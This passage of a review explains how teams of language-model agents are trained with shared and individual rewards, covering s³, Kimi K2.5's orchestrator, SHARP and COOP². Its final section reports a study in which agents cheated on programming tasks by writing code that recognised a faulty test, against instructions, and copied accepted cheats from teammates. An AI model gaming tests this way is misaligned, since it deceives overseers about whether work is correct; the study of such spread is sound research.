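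GARDEN's search needed at most 30 training runs for its candidates and probes, or about 150 million steps. The same search with hundreds of agents would usually take much more compute, because every step involves more agents. Designing the reward with a small team and reusing it with a large one would avoid this, but the reward can fail at the larger size. In the lifting game, a reward that leads seven robots to the optimum makes a team of eight tidy shelves instead. GARDEN's success in going from eight units to ten is encouraging, but there seem to be no published tests of a language model's reward on teams of hundreds.

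## What happens when the agents are language models?

When the agents are language models, the number of joint actions is almost useless for judging how hard a team is to train. Each action is a piece of text, such as a message to a teammate or a command to a tool, which the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible 20-token texts. A single agent therefore has far more actions than a hundred warehouse robots have joint actions, and four agents have 10^400 joint actions.

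Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection, puts nearly all the probability on sensible texts, and the prompt narrows the choice further. A team that picked among these texts at random would almost never write a readable sentence, let alone earn a reward. In one of the tasks below, teams of four language models succeeded in 1.6% of attempts before any training on it, so the reward was sparse but common enough to learn from. Difficulty depends on how often the texts a team is likely to write lead to success, and this rate can still fall quickly when more agents have to get something right.

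### One reward for the whole team

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained teams of small language models to organise themselves. All the agents are copies of one model, with no leader, roles or turn order. They work at the same time, each on its own copy of the task and with its own limit on tokens. They can share information only by sending messages, which their teammates choose when to read. The team reward is

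R = S × (1 − 0.25 × fraction of the team's token allowance used),

where S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. A success is worth between 0.75 and 1, so teams gain by avoiding redundant messages. A failure is worth 0 however many tokens it took, so a struggling team gains nothing by giving up early.

The method doesn't try to work out which agent deserves the credit. It compares whole teams instead.

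1. Eight teams of four attempt the same problem independently.
2. Each team's advantage is its reward minus the average of the eight, divided by their standard deviation.
3. Every token that any member wrote receives the team's advantage, whether it belongs to a message, a tool command or private reasoning. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If two of the eight teams succeed, and we ignore the token cost, everything they wrote gets an advantage of about 1.73, and everything the other six teams wrote gets −0.58. A pointless message in a successful team gets the same advantage as the decisive one. This is cross-agent noise again, and Jha and colleagues note that it increases with team size. They trained only with four agents, then tested the same policies in teams of up to 16.

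### When every agent's information is needed

In the information aggregation task, each agent gets a private number from 1 to 99, and at least one agent has to submit the whole team's numbers in ascending order. Sorting the numbers is easy, but an agent can't do it until the others have sent theirs. After training, teams of four succeeded 93% of the time. With the same amount of practice, agents that learned by imitating successful teams reached 35%, and agents each rewarded only for their own list reached 13%.

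A model trained by imitation copies everything a successful team did, including its redundant messages, and learns nothing from failures. Comparing teams favoured a more efficient routine, in which every agent broadcasts its number exactly once. Early in training, few teams did this, and about half had an agent that never sent its number. The teams that used the single broadcast succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that conversed through direct messages. By the end of training, about 80% of teams used it.

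The task gets harder with more agents because its coupling grows with the team. Suppose each transfer of a number, from sending to correct recording, succeeds independently with probability q. An agent needs N − 1 transfers, and any of the N agents may be the one that succeeds, so the team's chance is at most

N q^(N−1).

For large teams, the exponential term dominates, as it does for any reward that requires every agent. With q = 0.7, the limit is 66% for eight agents, 24% for twelve and 8% for sixteen. With q = 0.9, the limit does not restrict a team of sixteen, but it falls to 0.3% for a team of one hundred.

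Without retraining, teams of eight succeeded about 55% of the time, compared with about 2% for imitation. With twelve agents, the lead over both alternatives shrank to 18 percentage points, and with sixteen every method struggled. This decline is steeper than it would be with a constant q. If a single agent had to collect all the numbers, 93% success with four agents would mean that each transfer works about 98% of the time, which would still give 85% with eight. In larger teams, each agent has more messages to track within the same token allowance, and these agents had never trained with more than three teammates. Even in teams of four, most failures late in training came from agents that had received every number but submitted a wrong one.

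In this task, the number of possible states of an agent's inbox grows exponentially with the number of agents, N. Each state is a different set of teammates who have reported, so there are 8 states with four agents and 32,768 with sixteen. This growth does little harm because the agent needs only a rule such as "wait until N − 1 different teammates have reported", rather than a separate response to each state.

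### Why individual rewards taught agents to stay silent

An agent's number only helps its teammates complete their lists, so an agent rewarded only for its own list gains nothing directly by sending the number and uses tokens to do so. Agents trained this way increasingly read their messages before sending anything, and many never sent their number. Late in training, silent agents submitted a correct list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent messages. Teams with a silent agent did worse overall, however. Part of the gap between silent and sending agents arises automatically, because an agent that withholds its number leaves its teammates with incomplete lists.

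The way the method calculated advantages may have made this worse. It compared each agent's reward with the average for all 32 agents working on the same problem, including the agent's own three teammates. An agent could raise its own advantage by staying silent, because its silence could lower its teammates' rewards and therefore the average.

### When any agent can succeed

The second task in the study, decentralised exploration, is a maze with 27 dead ends, one of which contains the exit. Each agent searches its own copy, and the team succeeds as soon as one agent gets out. A team of independent agents therefore succeeds more often as it grows, following the 1 − (1 − p)^N formula for tasks that any agent can complete. Training a team to communicate is worthwhile only if that team beats the same number of agents trained alone.

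| Agents | Lead of communicating team over independent agents (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −8.3 |
| 2 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 0.5 |
| 12 | −1.6 |
| 16 | 0.0 |

With four agents, the communicating team succeeded 89.6% of the time and the independent agents 80.2%. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between communicating and independent agents is statistically significant with six agents but not with four. Communicating agents claimed different branches of the maze and reported the ones they had finished, which reduced duplicated work. In larger groups, independent agents almost always found the exit even without communicating.

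Teams trained with individual rewards succeeded 90.6% of the time here, about the same as teams trained with the shared reward. Jha and colleagues explain that any agent can reach the exit by itself, so teammates' reports help it earn its own reward. This explanation is incomplete because only the first agent to reach the exit was rewarded, and a helpful report could let a teammate get there first.

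The demonstrations may be a better explanation, since they taught the agents to cooperate in the maze before any training on rewards, and individual rewards only had to preserve that cooperation. The agents first learned to copy scripted explorers that announced which branch they would take and reported dead ends. This alone brought teams of four to 84.9%. Training on rewards then added only 4.7 points with the shared reward and 5.7 with individual ones, and agents with the shared reward kept using the script's two kinds of message throughout.

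Without demonstrations, the shared reward raised success only from 2.6% to 13.5%, no better than four agents trained alone. The number-sharing teams needed no demonstrations, although their prompt included an example broadcast. Pretraining and a prompt made the right behaviour likely enough to reinforce in the number-sharing task but not in the other. The models were small (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters), and each result comes from a single training run, so repeating the experiments could change some of the findings.

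### Training only the orchestrator

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a much larger system that avoids most of the credit problem by training only one agent. This agent, the orchestrator, is a language model that divides a task into parts and creates sub-agents to work on them in parallel. The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their results as observations. The final answer alone doesn't show how well each sub-agent did, but the sub-agents don't learn, so training doesn't require dividing credit among them. Training is therefore a single-agent problem, even though the system can run up to 100 sub-agents.

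The orchestrator's reward is

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf.

The last term, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it tends to settle into doing all the work itself. Alone, this bonus would encourage it to create many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards it for subtasks that the sub-agents complete. Both extra terms can change the goal, but their weights fall to zero during training, so the orchestrator eventually learns from the result alone. OpenAI Five similarly phased out its individual rewards.

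Training also limits the number of critical steps, which are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step and three sub-agents take 10, 10 and 40, the stage counts as 41. Dividing the same work evenly among the sub-agents reduces this to 21, but adding idle sub-agents doesn't reduce it.

On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the score rose from 60.6 with one agent to 78.4 with the swarm. On WideSearch, which involves collecting many facts, it rose from 72.7 to 79.0. But a single agent that cleared old material from its working memory scored 74.9 on BrowseComp, so a team isn't necessary for much of that gain. The Kimi Team didn't report how much each reward term contributed. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other public industrial system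 whose developers disclosed training its orchestrator this way.

An outside test suggests the trained orchestrator still creates some parallel work of little value. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

### Credit for each worker

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) instead trains every agent. In its method, SHARP, a planner assigns subtasks to workers, and one shared model plays all the roles. Each agent's reward combines three parts: whether the final answer was right, how much the agent contributed, and whether its tool commands were valid.

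The paper describes the contribution as Shapley-based, but for a worker the method calculates

(result of the full run) − (result with that worker's part masked out).

This is a difference reward rather than a Shapley value, so two workers who find the same crucial fact each get 0, like the two robots at the north shelf. The planner's contribution is proportional to the average of its workers' positive scores, so it would also be 0 if the planner sent a second worker to check the first one's correct answer. The shared reward for a right answer still gives the planner some reason to check.

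SHARP's improvements were modest. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 32.56 on four sets of research questions, compared with 30.81 for the best method without individual credit. On one of the sets, the score rose from 47.00 to 47.60 when only the planner received credit, to 48.00 when only the workers did, and to 50.76 when both did.

The share of worker calls that made the answer worse fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, and the share that made it better rose from 11.03% to 12.96%. The remaining calls, about 83%, made no measurable difference. Some were probably wasted, but the figure also includes duplicated work and good work in runs that failed for other reasons.

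### Adding agents without training

Larger teams of untrained language models can also lose time to discussion. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of three and six agents in a Minecraft-like game where collecting coal takes two agents and collecting iron or diamonds takes three. These requirements were the same for both team sizes, so the larger team should have found it easier to gather enough agents.

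With GPT-5.4 and no communication, the average score fell from 809 to 691. Scores varied so much over the five runs that this difference could easily be due to chance. When agents spoke in turn before acting, the drop was clearer, from 182 to 35. Games had a time limit, and the longer discussions cut the number of steps the team completed from 54 to 21. But communication sometimes helped weaker models. Six agents using GPT-5.4 mini averaged 142 with a leader and 87 without communication.

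These results don't show what happens when coupling grows with the team. Yang and colleagues' second environment can increase the number of agents, the weight of the blocks they push and the size of the grid together, but they reported results only for a fixed set of blocks.

### How a cheat spreads through a team

Sharing discoveries can also spread ways to exploit a flawed reward. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave language-model agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Correct code failed that test, so agents could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. The instructions forbade this and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

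When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The models' weights never changed, so the agents picked up the behaviour from what they read. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but the effect also appeared in every other OpenAI model tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

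A larger team is more likely to find a sparse reward, and by the same formula it is more likely to find a loophole. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 69%. Once the record marks that cheat as accepted, the agents are no longer independent, and most of the team may copy it. A flawed check could do further damage in training, because with a shared reward like the one in *s³*, one agent's successful cheat would also reinforce everything its teammates wrote.

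Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that cheating spreads because an "accepted" label acts as permission and because the cheat itself shows agents a method that works. On this account, rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

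Cheating also carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The submissions were unlabelled. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

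Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks down to 12%. In small teams, however, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the record hadn't labelled it. Vaid therefore recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.
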